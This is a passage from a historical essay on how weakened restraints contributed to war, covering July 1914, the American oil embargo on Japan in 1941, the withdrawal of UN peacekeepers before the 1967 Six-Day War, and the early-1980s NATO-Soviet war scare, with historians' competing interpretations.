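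Copeland has the stronger argument in this exchange. Russia was growing stronger, so it and France had good reason to wait, and their belief that Germany was about to attack can explain their readiness to fight in late July. Poincaré's remark is weak evidence about July because he made it after Germany had declared war on France. But Copeland's claim that Germany preferred war to any settlement fits badly with Bethmann's telegram of 30 July. Jarausch (1969) argues in *The Illusion of Limited War* that Bethmann took a "calculated risk", backing a local war that he wanted while accepting that it might become a continental one. This reading fits both facts. Mombauer reaches a similar judgement about most decision-makers in Vienna and Berlin.

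If that is right, intentions changed over time. The governments that tightened alliances and drew up faster war plans before 1914 mostly wanted to deter their rivals or survive an attack. In July 1914, Austro-Hungarian leaders chose a war with Serbia and German leaders told them to go ahead. Both knew that Russia might fight, so they were at the very least reckless. Russian leaders also knew the danger when they mobilised, but they were responding to a crisis that others had created.

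The crises of 1912 and 1913 come closest to testing whether the lost restraints made a difference. Austria-Hungary had the same quarrel with Serbia then, but Germany withheld its support, Grey mediated, and no general war followed. Copeland can explain this by saying that Germany did not yet want a war, in which case a conference in 1914 would only have delayed it. But Bethmann did change course briefly once he saw that Russia was serious and Britain would probably fight, which counts against Copeland's explanation. At least one of the people who had taken the gamble was still weighing its risks, so an earlier warning from London or refusal from Berlin could have had more effect than either had by 30 July.

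## Japan and the United States, 1930 to 1941: trade closed and oil cut off

On 7 December 1941 Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, and within hours it also attacked British Malaya and the Philippines. The United States had stopped selling oil to Japan more than four months earlier. Germany and Russia were still trading when they went to war in 1914, so the Pacific war is a better test of whether losing an economic restraint can lead to war. The test is complicated, though, because Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the Americans gave Japan's conquests as their reason for restricting trade.

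### Markets and treaties, 1930 to 1937

Japan had to import most of its raw materials, and it paid for them with exports such as silk and cotton cloth. In 1930 the United States raised its tariffs steeply through the Smoot-Hawley Act, and in 1932 Britain and its dominions agreed to favour one another's goods. These governments were trying to protect their own producers during the Depression, but their tariffs strengthened the case of Japanese officers who argued that a country with so few resources could not rely on foreign markets and should control its own supplies. In September 1931 Japanese army officers stationed in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, began to seize the region without their government's permission.

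The League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War had set up to settle international disputes, refused to recognise Japan's conquest of Manchuria but did not impose sanctions. It had therefore already proved a weak restraint when Japan announced in 1933 that it would leave.

The end of the naval treaties mattered more. Under the Washington treaty of 1922, Japan could have three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. The three powers also promised not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific. These terms made it hard for Japan or the United States to attack the other across the ocean. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it was ending the treaty. It walked out of another naval conference in January 1936, and the limits expired at the end of that year.

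By 1940 Japan's navy was more powerful than the combined American and British fleets in the Pacific, according to Louis Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, part of a US Army history. Japan had left the naval treaties to make itself safer, but it would soon lose the lead this had given it. In July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the US Navy by about 70%, and Japan had no hope of keeping up.

Restraints inside Japan weakened too. Naval officers murdered the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in 1932. In 1936 army rebels killed the finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, who had tried to hold down military spending. The government adopted the army's programme that year. It called for a "firm position" on the Asian continent, which in practice meant conquering China, and for expansion into Southeast Asia to make Japan self-sufficient.

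At first, the programme had the opposite effect. The war in China used up fuel and other supplies, and Japan kept buying most of its oil from the United States, the country that objected most strongly to the war. In *From a Japanese Asset Freeze to a De Facto Japanese Embargo*, Jaeik Ahn (2024) gives two estimates for 1938, one that American oil met 73% of Japan's oil needs and another that it made up 71% of Japan's oil imports.

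### Export limits and a rush to buy

The United States ended its commercial treaty with Japan in January 1940, which left it free to restrict exports. In July it began to require licences for exports of aviation gasoline of 87 octane or higher. The historian Jonathan Utley, whose account Ahn summarises, thinks officials chose 87 to protect the supply for American military aircraft, which used 100 octane, without hurting Japan too much.

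Japan responded by buying large amounts of gasoline that fell just below the limit. Its total oil imports reached 5.9 million kilolitres in 1940, the most in any year from 1937 to 1941. In *The Export of Petroleum Products to Japan*, a State Department memorandum of April 1941, Charles Yost counted licences for 9.2 million barrels of gasoline since the previous July, more than twice what Japan normally imported in a year before the war. American sales were therefore unusually high while Japan had growing reason to expect them to stop.

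American officials had a good idea of what stopping oil exports to Japan might do. In March and April 1941, naval intelligence and the export control office studied Japan's dependence on oil and concluded that it had enough in storage for about two years of war. If its imports ended, they found, Japan could replace them only by seizing the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. They also concluded that only an embargo on all kinds of oil would exploit this weakness. President Franklin Roosevelt had resisted such an embargo since his Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, first proposed it in 1940.

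### How a freeze became an embargo

On 2 July 1941, Japan's leaders decided to go ahead with their plans for Indochina, a French colony whose north they already occupied, even if this led to war with Britain and the United States. Bases in the south would put Malaya, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies within reach. American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages, and Roosevelt's cabinet agreed on 18 July to respond by freezing Japanese assets in the United States. Roosevelt opposed stopping oil sales because he feared Japan would attack the Indies and spread the war across the Pacific. The cabinet settled for capping the quantity sold and lowering the octane limit.

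When the cabinet met again on 24 July, Roosevelt said he wanted to put a noose around Japan's neck but not tighten it yet. He refused to exempt oil from the freeze, and he wanted officials to be able to change from day to day how strictly they applied it. Sumner Welles, who was running the State Department while Secretary of State Cordell Hull was ill, said a committee of officials would make those decisions.

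That afternoon Roosevelt met the Japanese ambassador, Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles)* (1941) records that the president said he had let Japan go on buying oil because cutting it off would have given Japan a reason or an excuse to move against the Dutch East Indies. He also offered to seek an agreement making Indochina neutral, like Switzerland, if Japan withdrew. Nomura doubted that his government could back down without losing face. The freeze took effect on 26 July.

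A Japanese company now needed two licences to buy American oil, one to export the oil and another to pay for it with frozen dollars. The committee that controlled the payments had members from the State, Treasury and Justice departments, and its leading figure was Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state. On 29 July Acheson told the committee that Welles wanted it to do nothing about Japanese applications for the coming week. The next day George Luthringer, a State Department economist, proposed that the United States issue no licences for two weeks and then allow Japan to exchange silk for limited amounts of oil. Under his plan, the United States would not tell Japan its general policy during this time.

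Roosevelt saw part of this plan. In a letter of 31 July, *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt*, Welles proposed limiting oil sales to the amounts Japan had bought in 1935 and 1936 and excluding anything Japan could turn into aviation fuel. He also mentioned that the committee was holding applications "without action" for the time being. Roosevelt approved the recommendations with the note "SW OK."

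On 1 August, Welles cancelled the existing licences by telegram (*The Acting Secretary of State to Collectors of Customs*, 1941), and the government later issued some new ones. Rules that the Treasury Department (1941) set out on 7 August required officials to refuse payment for oil unless the buyer had an export licence. The rules still allowed Japan to buy some oil, but when Acheson reported to Welles on 16 August, only $180,000 of the $2.1 million of oil that Japan had applied for had an export licence, and his committee was withholding the payment licences even for that. Britain and the Dutch East Indies stopped their sales at American request, which left Japan with almost nowhere else to buy. In late September, all three governments agreed to continue the restrictions.

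Historians have found no order from Roosevelt for a complete embargo. Irvine Anderson argued that a "bureaucratic tangle" stopped oil that the president meant to sell. Utley argued that Acheson imposed the embargo on his own authority. Herbert Feis had earlier interpreted the decision of 24 July as letting the amount of oil depend on events. Edward Miller found that the State Department approved just 8% of Japanese applications for oil in August, so Acheson's committee was not the only obstacle.

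Ahn argues that Roosevelt and Hull tacitly approved of the embargo. On 28 August Nomura complained to both that the oil had stopped. Roosevelt answered that Japan could buy its quota, but neither he nor Hull did anything to make this happen. Hull had said in early August that Japan would probably see the complete loss of its oil as a deserved penalty for invading Indochina.

Ahn seems right about the first two weeks, because Welles had asked for the pause and Roosevelt knew of it. Ahn's case is weaker for mid-August, when trade was supposed to resume and Acheson kept blocking it. But after 28 August Roosevelt could have corrected any misunderstanding with a single instruction. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* suggests he feared looking like an appeaser. Whatever his reason, the embargo was his policy by September, even if it hadn't been in July.

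### Eighteen months of oil

Japan's leaders had accepted a general risk of war, but they did not expect the United States to cut off their oil in response to the occupation of southern Indochina. In that respect the occupation was inadvertent escalation. They urgently reviewed how long Japan could hold out. Admiral Nagano Osami, the navy chief of staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war. Suzuki Teiichi, who headed the government's planning board, thought Japan would collapse within two years under the blockade, even without a war.

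A rough calculation shows why these two figures made waiting look dangerous. Common estimates put Japan's stored oil in 1941 at close to 8 million kilolitres. If that would last eighteen months at war or two years at peace under the embargo, Japan would use about 440,000 kilolitres a month while fighting and about 330,000 while waiting. Each month of waiting would therefore use up about three weeks' worth of oil for fighting.

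| War begins | Oil left (million kilolitres) | Months the fleet could fight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 1941 | 8.0 | 18 |
| December 1941 | 6.7 | 15 |
| August 1942 | 4.0 | 9 |
| February 1943 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| August 1943 | 0 | 0 |

This simplifies the two statements, since Nagano was talking about the fleet and Suzuki about the whole economy. It also leaves out oil that Japan could produce at home or capture. But the war plan was meant to capture oil, and a fleet without fuel could not have carried it out. Meanwhile, the Americans were building ships and reinforcing the Philippines. As in the earlier two-period example of shifting power, a state could prefer a bad war now to a worse position later.

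Before the embargo, Japan had much less reason to rush into war. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that standard bargaining models do not predict that a rising state will start a war, because it gains strength by waiting. The embargo meant that Japan would instead grow weaker the longer it waited.

The shortage was also a reason to seek a settlement. Nagano doubted that Japan could win a sweeping victory in the time available, and he first advised giving up the alliance with Germany and Italy and reaching an agreement with the United States. The army disagreed. On 6 September the leadership decided to keep negotiating but to finish preparing for war by the end of October. By 24 September Nagano had joined the army chief of staff in demanding a decision by 15 October at the latest. In their letter they cited the shortage of supplies, approaching bad weather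 and the time needed to move troops.

The deadline made a settlement harder to reach. Japan's leaders had little reason to believe that concessions would bring the oil back, because the Americans had deliberately left their policy vague. Morton writes that the prime minister, Prince Konoe Fumimaro, asked to meet Roosevelt in person, but the Americans insisted on first settling the main issues, including the withdrawal of Japanese troops from China. On 14 October Konoe urged the war minister, General Tojo Hideki, to "give in for a time" on the withdrawal. Tojo refused, Konoe resigned, and Tojo replaced him.

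### Copeland's theory of expected trade

Dale Copeland, who blamed the First World War on Germany's fear of Russian growth, argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that the trade a government expects in future restrains it, and that its current trade can be a poor guide to those expectations. This general theory fits this case well. He defends it against three critics in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016).

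In his example, a country's economy produces 100 units without trade and 110 with it. Once the country depends on imports, losing them would reduce its output to 85, so it has 25 units at stake. Suppose its leaders expect war to yield 95 after costs. If they see an 80% chance that trade will continue, peace is worth 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 85 = 105, and they choose peace. If they see only a 20% chance, peace is worth 90 and they fight. Current trade is the same in both cases. The leaders prefer war whenever they put the chance of continued trade below 40%.

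In the year before the freeze, Japan bought large amounts of American oil, partly because it expected the United States to cut off the supply. Anyone who measured the economic restraint on war by current trade would therefore have found it unusually strong, even though Japan did not expect that trade to last.

Gartzke objects that Copeland's distinction adds nothing, because the cost of a war has always included the future trade it would destroy. Benjamin Fordham, one of the critics in the roundtable, makes a similar point and sees the theory as a more careful version of the usual argument that trade makes war expensive. They are probably right about the logic, but Copeland's version is still useful because many statistical studies measure only current trade.

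Patrick Shea, another critic, asks why Japan did not attack before it lost its oil if it could see the loss coming. He also argues that expectations about trade could no longer explain much once trade had stopped. Copeland answers that governments usually try diplomacy first, and that Japan tried three times in 1941 to get the sanctions relaxed. Japan's war plans support him, because they required the forces to call off the attack if the talks succeeded, even after the final order. Japan's expectations could therefore still change after trade had ended. Shea also notes that a country can adjust to losing its imports and recover economically. But this takes years, and Japan's leaders feared that the United States and the Soviet Union would pull further ahead in the meantime.

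### Would Japan have fought anyway?

The most serious problem for an economic explanation is that Japan had already been fighting in China for four years when it lost its oil. It invaded while it could still buy American fuel, and it used that fuel to keep fighting. The tariffs of 1930 came before Japan seized Manchuria, but Japanese leaders had wanted to dominate the region for decades. Richard Maass, the third critic in the roundtable, doubts that Japan's fear of decline can be separated from its desire to expand. By 1940, Japan's own actions had largely caused the poor outlook for its trade.

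Copeland accepts that Japan was determined to attack either north or south in 1941. He thinks that if a deal had restored its oil, Japan would have attacked the Soviet Union, which was struggling to survive a German invasion, and that Roosevelt kept the sanctions in place knowing they would turn Japan south. If so, Japan would have attacked another country even without the embargo, which affected only its choice of target.

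The evidence from that summer does not fully support the claim about Roosevelt's motives. Welles told a British official on 9 August that a clash would come sooner or later if Japan kept trying to dominate the Pacific. But he wanted to use the talks to delay it until the United States was better prepared, without easing any of the sanctions. American officials seem to have been trying to put pressure on Japan and gain time at once, without realizing how much sooner the sanctions might bring war.

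American leaders knew that an oil embargo could lead to war with Japan. Roosevelt had described the danger to his cabinet on 18 July and to Nomura six days later. But they came to think the danger was smaller. *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs* argued on 31 July that Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had made Japan less likely to respond to an embargo by promptly attacking the Indies. Acheson thought "no rational Japanese" could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. The American leaders did not want a war with Japan in 1941, but they took a risk they had been warned about and underestimated it.

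Acheson foresaw how a war would end but misjudged what Japan would do, because he compared war with peace as it had been before the embargo. HistoryNet describes the choices Japan saw in mid-1941 as economic ruin, giving in to the American demand to leave China, or war with a much stronger country. It cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who considers the decision for war rational in the sense that Japan's leaders consciously weighed these options against their own values. They hoped to seize Southeast Asia quickly, fortify it and negotiate a favourable peace, though many of them doubted that this would work. *A High-Stakes Gamble*, Jeff Kingston's review of Eri Hotta's *Japan 1941*, notes that leading officers, diplomats and even the emperor privately had deep reservations but collectively supported the attack.

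Sagan explains why the leaders thought they had to choose between such bad options, but he takes their values as given. Leaving China would have humiliated the army but not destroyed Japan. Fordham suggests that years of intimidation and assassination had helped fill the government with people who would rather risk a losing war than give up Japan's status as a great power. Different leaders might have accepted Konoe's advice in October. Japan's leaders therefore chose the war, and by December they had planned it thoroughly.

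In late November each side considered a temporary deal. Japan offered to pull its troops out of southern Indochina in return for oil and an end to American interference in its dealings with China. Hull regarded this as virtually a surrender, but his department drafted a counter-offer for a truce, and American military leaders supported it because they wanted more time. Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese leader, protested bitterly, and Winston Churchill backed him. On 26 November Hull dropped the truce and gave Japan a note calling for it to leave both China and Indochina. The Japanese carriers left for Hawaii on the same date. A truce that included some oil would have weakened the navy's case for attacking before winter, but it would not have narrowed the two governments' disagreement over China.

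## Egypt and Israel, May to June 1967: a false warning and the departure of peacekeepers

A false warning set off the Six-Day War of 1967. On 13 May the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria. Egypt sent its army into Sinai, the desert peninsula on Israel's border, and then told the United Nations peacekeepers there to leave. Israel attacked on 5 June. Within six days it had taken Sinai and the Gaza Strip from Egypt, the West Bank and East Jerusalem from Jordan, and the Golan Heights from Syria.

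### What the peacekeepers did

Israel had occupied Sinai once before, in 1956, when it invaded Egypt together with Britain and France. It withdrew in 1957 after the American government promised to support its access to the Strait of Tiran, the narrow passage to Israel's southern port of Eilat. The UN Emergency Force, or UNEF, moved in between the Egyptian and Israeli armies.

By May 1967 the force had 3,378 members from seven countries, but only 32 manned the positions at Sharm el Sheikh, which overlooks the strait. In the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the withdrawal* (1967), Secretary-General U Thant explained that so small a force had kept the border quiet because Egypt had agreed to keep its own soldiers out of a zone along the whole line, and did so for more than ten years. Israel refused to have peacekeepers on its side, so the force depended entirely on Egypt's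 consent.

Because of the empty zone, Egyptian troops could not approach Israel without pushing past UN posts, which would have given Israel some warning. The peacekeepers also watched the line and dealt with infiltrators from both sides.

The UN soldiers were also useful to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. He claimed to lead the Arab struggle against Israel, yet Israeli ships sailed past his coast. While the soldiers held Sharm el Sheikh, he did not have to choose between stopping those ships and openly letting them through. Rival Arab governments mocked him for hiding behind the UN, but having an excuse not to act helped keep the peace. UN Secretary-General U Thant wrote that the quarrel over the Strait of Tiran had lain dormant "only because of the presence of UNEF."

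### 13 to 15 May: the warning and the check

The Soviet report was easy to believe. Syria was supporting Palestinian raids into Israel, and on 7 April Israeli pilots had shot down six Syrian fighters, two of them over Damascus. On 11 May the head of Israeli military intelligence, Aharon Yariv, told reporters that if the raids continued, Israel would take limited military action to topple the Syrian government or to make Egypt restrain it. Israel meant such threats to deter Syria, but *The Six Day War* (Siman-Tov and Even, 2018), a study of Israel's intelligence assessments, lists them among the reasons the false report was believed.

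According to Elbahtimy's *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War*, Soviet officials delivered the warning through at least three channels. They told Anwar Sadat, the speaker of Egypt's parliament, while he was passing through Moscow, and they told Egyptian intelligence and the foreign ministry in Cairo. They spoke of about eleven Israeli brigades. *May 1967* (2017), on a blog by the editor of The Middle East Journal, recounts that the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vladimir Semenov, said Israel would attack between 17 and 21 May.

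Egypt had signed a defence pact with Syria the previous November, and on 14 May its troops began to move into Sinai. On the same day the chief of staff, General Mohamed Fawzi, flew to Syria. He found no sign of Israeli troop concentrations, and the Syrians were not on the alert expected of a country about to be invaded. On 15 May he reported this to Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, who ran the armed forces, but Amer showed no reaction. Fawzi wrote in his memoirs that he then began to suspect the reported Israeli troops were not the main reason for the mobilisation.

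Israel and the United States also denied the report. On 17 May U Thant told the Egyptian government that UN observers had seen no troop movements that should cause undue concern.

Richard Parker, then a diplomat at the American embassy in Cairo, points out in *The June War* (Parker, 1992) that Egypt had an easy way out on 15 or 16 May. It could have announced that its troops had scared Israel off, withdrawn them and taken the credit, but it did not.

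Egypt's leaders may have been waiting for a chance to get rid of UNEF. Fawzi wrote that both Nasser and Amer had told him before 1967 that they wanted to use any suitable crisis to do so. But he published this after a catastrophic defeat, when both men were dead. Nasser's own statements conflict. He told air force officers on 22 May that "we had no plan before 13 May," but four days later he told trade unionists that he had been carrying out a plan approved in advance.

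Nasser and Amer also overrated their army. In December 1966 Egypt's own planning staff had warned that the country could not take on Israel while a third of its forces were fighting in Yemen, but Amer apparently did not act on the warning. American analysts guessed on 26 May, in the CIA's *The Six-Day War* (1967), that Nasser had first acted because of Israeli threats against Syria and a wish to restore his standing among Arabs. They thought these motives could not explain everything he had done since, and that he had probably decided his forces had improved.

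The most likely account combines these explanations. The report started the mobilisation, but within two days the mobilisation was bringing Nasser so much acclaim that it no longer depended on the report. Checking a warning, whether from a spy or an AI system, helps only if leaders are still willing to change course.

The Israelis made the opposite mistake. Yariv heard that Syria was warning Egypt of an imminent Israeli attack, but he thought little of it because he knew Israel was not planning one. His officers did not ask what Egypt would do if it believed the warning.

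### 16 to 18 May: the UN force is told to leave

At 10 p.m. on 16 May, an Egyptian brigadier handed the UN commander, General Indar Jit Rikhye, a letter asking him to withdraw his troops from the border for their own safety. The brigadier added that Egyptian forces had to control Sharm el Sheikh and El Sabha, a border post in Sinai, that night. Rikhye answered that he took orders only from the Secretary-General.

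U Thant told Egypt's representative in New York that Egypt was entitled to end the mission, but that he would treat a request for partial withdrawal as a request for complete withdrawal. Peacekeepers, he said, could not "stand aside in order to enable the two sides to resume fighting." Mohamed Heikal, a newspaper publisher close to Nasser, later claimed that this all-or-nothing answer forced Nasser to occupy Sharm el Sheikh. According to the UN's chronology, the brigadier had already demanded Sharm el Sheikh before U Thant answered, which weakens Heikal's claim.

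Egyptian soldiers occupied the post at El Sabha on 17 May and forced UN sentries out of others the next day. Egypt's formal request for withdrawal reached U Thant at noon on 18 May, New York time. He wanted to appeal to Nasser to reconsider, but the Egyptian foreign minister advised him that Nasser would refuse. At about seven that evening, U Thant agreed to withdraw the force and warned Egypt that this might have "grave implications for peace."

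Many governments accused U Thant of giving in too quickly. He replied that the force could not stay without Egypt's consent, that two of the countries supplying troops were already pulling out, and that the buffer no longer existed once Egyptian soldiers had moved into it. He had also asked Israel that morning to accept the force on its side of the line, but the Israeli ambassador called the proposal entirely unacceptable.

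U Thant's defence is convincing with regard to the border. A few more days of consultation might have given Nasser time to reconsider, but 3,378 lightly armed soldiers could not have held back the Egyptian army. Peacekeepers on the Israeli side could still have separated the armies to some extent, though they could not have kept the strait open.

### From signal to threat

Israeli intelligence at first saw the Egyptian move into Sinai as defensive and meant to deter. It changed its assessment on 19 May, after the UN force had given up its positions. Yariv told the general staff that Egypt might have wanted only prestige but was now ready for escalation. The chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, said he would now rank the possibilities by danger rather than likelihood. Israel had called up some reserves on 16 May, and on the 19th ordered full mobilisation.

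Israel had therefore stopped trying to guess what Egypt intended, which is how a security dilemma usually gets worse. While UN peacekeepers were in place, an Egyptian army in Sinai could show support for Syria without being able to attack at short notice. After they left, that army directly faced Israel's.

Egyptian soldiers now also held Sharm el Sheikh, so Nasser had lost his excuse for leaving the Strait of Tiran open to Israeli ships. On 22 May he announced that he was closing it to them and to other ships carrying strategic cargoes, which the Washington Institute explains meant oil. Parker writes that Nasser knew Israel would consider this a reason for war. Accounts of how likely he thought war was at that moment range from 50% to 100%.

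Egypt may have escalated inadvertently when it moved troops in mid-May, not realising how Israel would interpret the move. It later closed the strait deliberately, and Israel's leaders would then have appeared to surrender if they did nothing.

### Why Israel could not wait

Prime Minister Levi Eshkol's cabinet put off a decision on 23 May and sent Foreign Minister Abba Eban abroad to look for help. Eban brought Washington an Israeli assessment that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. According to the US State Department's history of the crisis, American officials told him their intelligence did not show this. President Lyndon Johnson said he was exploring a British plan to reopen the strait, possibly with an international naval force, and twice told Eban that Israel would not be alone "unless it decides to go it alone." On 28 May the cabinet agreed to wait a little longer.

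But waiting was expensive for Israel. Its army consisted largely of reservists, who had left their jobs to join their units. With the reserves, it had about 264,000 soldiers, roughly one in ten of the country's some 2.7 million people. Time reported that Israel had been in a deep recession since 1965, with unemployment at 10%, so it was poorly placed to keep them mobilised. The general commanding Israel's southern front said Egypt might attack, wait behind its defences for Israel to attack, or simply stay in Sinai and exhaust Israel without a war.

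In the last week of May, Israel sent 30,000 reservists home. *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"* (Kurtulus, 2007) notes that historians do not know whether this was meant to save money or to make Egypt think the danger had passed. No source gives the daily cost of the mobilisation, and the cost may have mattered less than the military forecast. On 31 May, Yariv's research unit studied what would happen if Israel waited another two or three weeks. It expected Egypt to bring back troops from Yemen, receive new Soviet equipment and prepare its air force, so each day of waiting would reduce Israel's chances of controlling the air. It also expected Israel's threats to lose credibility and American support to weaken.

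The day before, King Hussein of Jordan had flown to Cairo and signed a defence pact with Nasser, whom he had long distrusted. According to Israeli intelligence, Hussein thought Israel was weak. Israel's raid on the Jordanian-held village of Samu in November 1966 gave him another reason to fear being left out, because it convinced him, according to Eurozine's *1967*, that Israel meant to take the West Bank. The pact would put an Egyptian general in charge of Jordan's army if war came, and Iraqi forces began moving into Jordan.

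By 3 June CIA analysts saw a "rapidly growing belief in Israel that time is running out" (*The Current Focus of the Near East Crisis*, 1967). They added that the Israelis still expected to win but feared that Egypt might strike first from the air. Egypt had moved aircraft to forward airfields in Sinai, where they looked more threatening and were easier to destroy on the ground. Both gave Israel a reason to attack first.

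Diplomacy was moving more slowly than the Israeli army could accept. The naval plan had little support, and Nasser's vice president, Zakaria Mohieddin, was not due in Washington until 7 June. Eshkol had brought the hawkish general Moshe Dayan into the government as defence minister. On 2 June Yariv told ministers not to regard the United States as a barrier to fast action. Johnson had asked Eshkol four times not to start a war, and the State Department's historian found no record that Johnson gave permission. But the Israelis guessed correctly that he would not punish them.

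The Israeli cabinet voted for war on 4 June, on Dayan's proposal, to prevent what it called an "imminent attack." The next morning Israeli pilots destroyed 304 of Egypt's 419 warplanes on the ground.

### A war nobody wanted, or a war of choice?

Siman-Tov and Even believe that most of the parties did not want a war, and doubt that it would have happened if all of them had had accurate intelligence. Parker, in *The June 1967 War* (1992), also thinks Egypt very probably stumbled into the crisis. Much of this is right, since Israel did not plan to invade Syria in mid-May and Egypt had no clear plan for fighting Israel. But the claim about intelligence is too strong, because Amer had an accurate report on 15 May and ignored it.

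Karsh (2017), in *The Six-Day War*, rejects the idea that the war was accidental. In his view the events of May explain only the timing, and the general cause was the Arab states' refusal to accept a Jewish state. That refusal was real, and Nasser said on 26 May that in a general war Egypt's basic aim would be to destroy Israel. But he had opposed Israel for years without fighting it over the strait, so hostility alone cannot explain why war came in June 1967. U Thant also blamed the underlying conflict, but he had an obvious interest in doing so.

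Popp (2006), in *Stumbling decidedly into the Six-Day War*, attacks the accident theory from the other side. Kurtulus summarises his conclusion as a "war of choice" for Israel. Popp relies on declassified American documents which suggest that Israel was in much less danger than its public believed:

| | Common published estimates | CIA figures that Popp uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Egyptian troops in Sinai | 80,000 or more | 50,000, in defensive positions |
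| Aircraft | 350 Israeli, 810 Arab | 256 Israeli and 222 Arab fighters ready for use |
| Soldiers | 264,000 Israeli, 410,000 Arab | 280,000 Israeli, 117,000 Arab near Israel's borders |

The two columns count slightly different things, which explains part of the gap. The CIA's figures are more relevant to an attack within days. Popp also disputes the historian Michael Oren's account of an Egyptian plan to attack in late May. Oren thinks Soviet pressure helped to stop that attack.

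Kurtulus reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether Israel's attack was pre-emptive, meaning a response to an imminent attack. He argues that pre-emption requires an acute crisis, rough military parity and weapons on both sides that a first strike could destroy. In his view, the crisis had eased by June and Israel's planes were safe in concrete shelters. His claim that the crisis had eased is weak, because Iraqi troops were entering Jordan and some of the calm came from Israeli deception. On 3 June, for example, Dayan told reporters that the government would give diplomacy a chance. Kurtulus's claim that the shelters were ready is also an inference from an earlier building programme.

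Still, the study of 31 May supports him and Popp on the main point. It assessed how much worse Israel's position would be in two or three weeks, which is the reasoning behind a preventive war. Fear of an Egyptian air strike made the decision more urgent, but on 5 June Israeli leaders chose to fight, expecting to win, while diplomats were still at work. Nasser's choice on 22 May was equally important, and both decisions were deliberate.

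### The claim of a Soviet plan

Ginor (2003), in *How The USSR Planned To Destroy Israel in 1967*, argues that the Soviet warning was deliberate disinformation, and that Soviet leaders wanted Egypt to provoke an Israeli attack so that they could intervene against the "aggressor." She and Gideon Remez developed the case in *Foxbats over Dimona* (2007), which says the aim was to destroy Israel's nuclear programme before it produced a usable weapon. They claim that Soviet pilots flew MiG-25s, known in the West as Foxbats, over the reactor at Dimona to prepare for this.

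In a review of *Foxbats over Dimona*, the historian Craig Daigle (2009) took the book seriously but found its evidence highly circumstantial. He objected that it relied on a short biography of a pilot from an American air force website, and on guesses about the contents of a government document whose text censors had removed entirely. Most other evidence suggested that Egyptians could have made the flights in older planes. Daigle also noted that a spokesman for the Russian air force later confirmed the Soviet flights in writing. If the spokesman was right, the flights happened, but reconnaissance over a reactor does not prove a plan to start a war.

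Records of the Egyptian defence minister's visit to Moscow from 25 to 28 May fit the theory less well. Elbahtimy found in the Egyptian minutes that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told the visitors, "what you achieved is enough." Soviet officials were reluctant to supply the advanced anti-aircraft missiles Egypt asked for, and they scheduled other deliveries for July and August. Semenov, who had passed on the warning two weeks earlier, privately begged an Egyptian diplomat not to let his country start a war.

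A plan to make Israel strike first would also require Egypt to hold its fire, as Ginor and Remez could answer. But such a plan would hardly require Moscow to tell Egypt to be satisfied, or to withhold missiles from an ally that Moscow expected Israel to bomb within days.

A simpler explanation is that Soviet officials believed the report. In interviews in Moscow in 1990, some of them told Parker that nobody had evaluated it properly and that senior people accepted it because it matched their view of Israel. In a Polish record published by the Wilson Center, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, said the warning was meant to save Syria from an expected Israeli attack. All these men had reason to deny a plot that had ended in disaster, so their accounts do not settle the matter. But their accounts do match what Soviet officials told Egypt before the war, when they did not yet know how it would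 end.

### What the loss of the UN force changed

Egypt removed the peacekeepers itself, either to make its support for Syria look serious or because it had wanted them gone for years. Their departure raised the risk of war. It let the armies face each other, which made a surprise attack more useful, and it forced Nasser to decide whether to close the Strait of Tiran in front of an excited Arab public. Israel's mobilisation then limited the time left to resolve the crisis.

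Egypt had also moved its army into Sinai in 1960, which also surprised Israeli intelligence. That time the UN force stayed, the strait remained open and there was no war. The comparison is imperfect, because Egypt and Syria were a single state then and Nasser may have had smaller ambitions. But in 1960 he could make a show of force and bring his troops home without first having to give up control of Sharm el Sheikh.

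## NATO and the Soviet Union, 1979 to 1983: lost contact and a war scare without a war

Judging how dangerous it is to lose a restraint requires counting both the wars that followed and the times, such as the early 1980s, when restraints weakened without a war. The Soviet Union and the United States cut back their high-level contacts, and new missiles could leave Soviet leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning of attack was real. In November 1983, while NATO rehearsed a nuclear war, Soviet air force units in East Germany and Poland prepared to fight one. The units returned to normal within about ten days. Historians still disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

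### Less contact and less warning

During the détente of the 1970s, the two superpowers signed arms treaties and held summits. Détente was already fading when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, the latest treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Early in 1981 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, suggested a summit. Ronald Reagan's new administration replied that talks would depend on how the Soviet Union behaved in Poland, Afghanistan and elsewhere. The administration was using contact to put pressure on the Soviet Union and did not want to bring war closer.

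Some contact survived. Yuri Andropov, who succeeded Brezhnev in November 1982, met the American vice president and secretary of state at Brezhnev's funeral, according to the historian Simon Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). In June 1983, Andropov told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador, that war "could happen through miscalculation."

In 1979 NATO had also decided to put Pershing II ballistic missiles and cruise missiles in Western Europe, starting in late 1983, to counter the Soviet Union's new SS-20 missiles. *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret 1990 study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, explains why the Pershing II's short flight time mattered. New radars and satellites had recently given the Soviet Union about 30 minutes' warning of an attack by missiles based in the United States, up from about 13. By Soviet calculations, the Pershing II cut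 the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. In an emergency that short, probably only the defence minister and the general secretary, Andropov, could order retaliation, and Andropov was seriously ill by autumn 1983.

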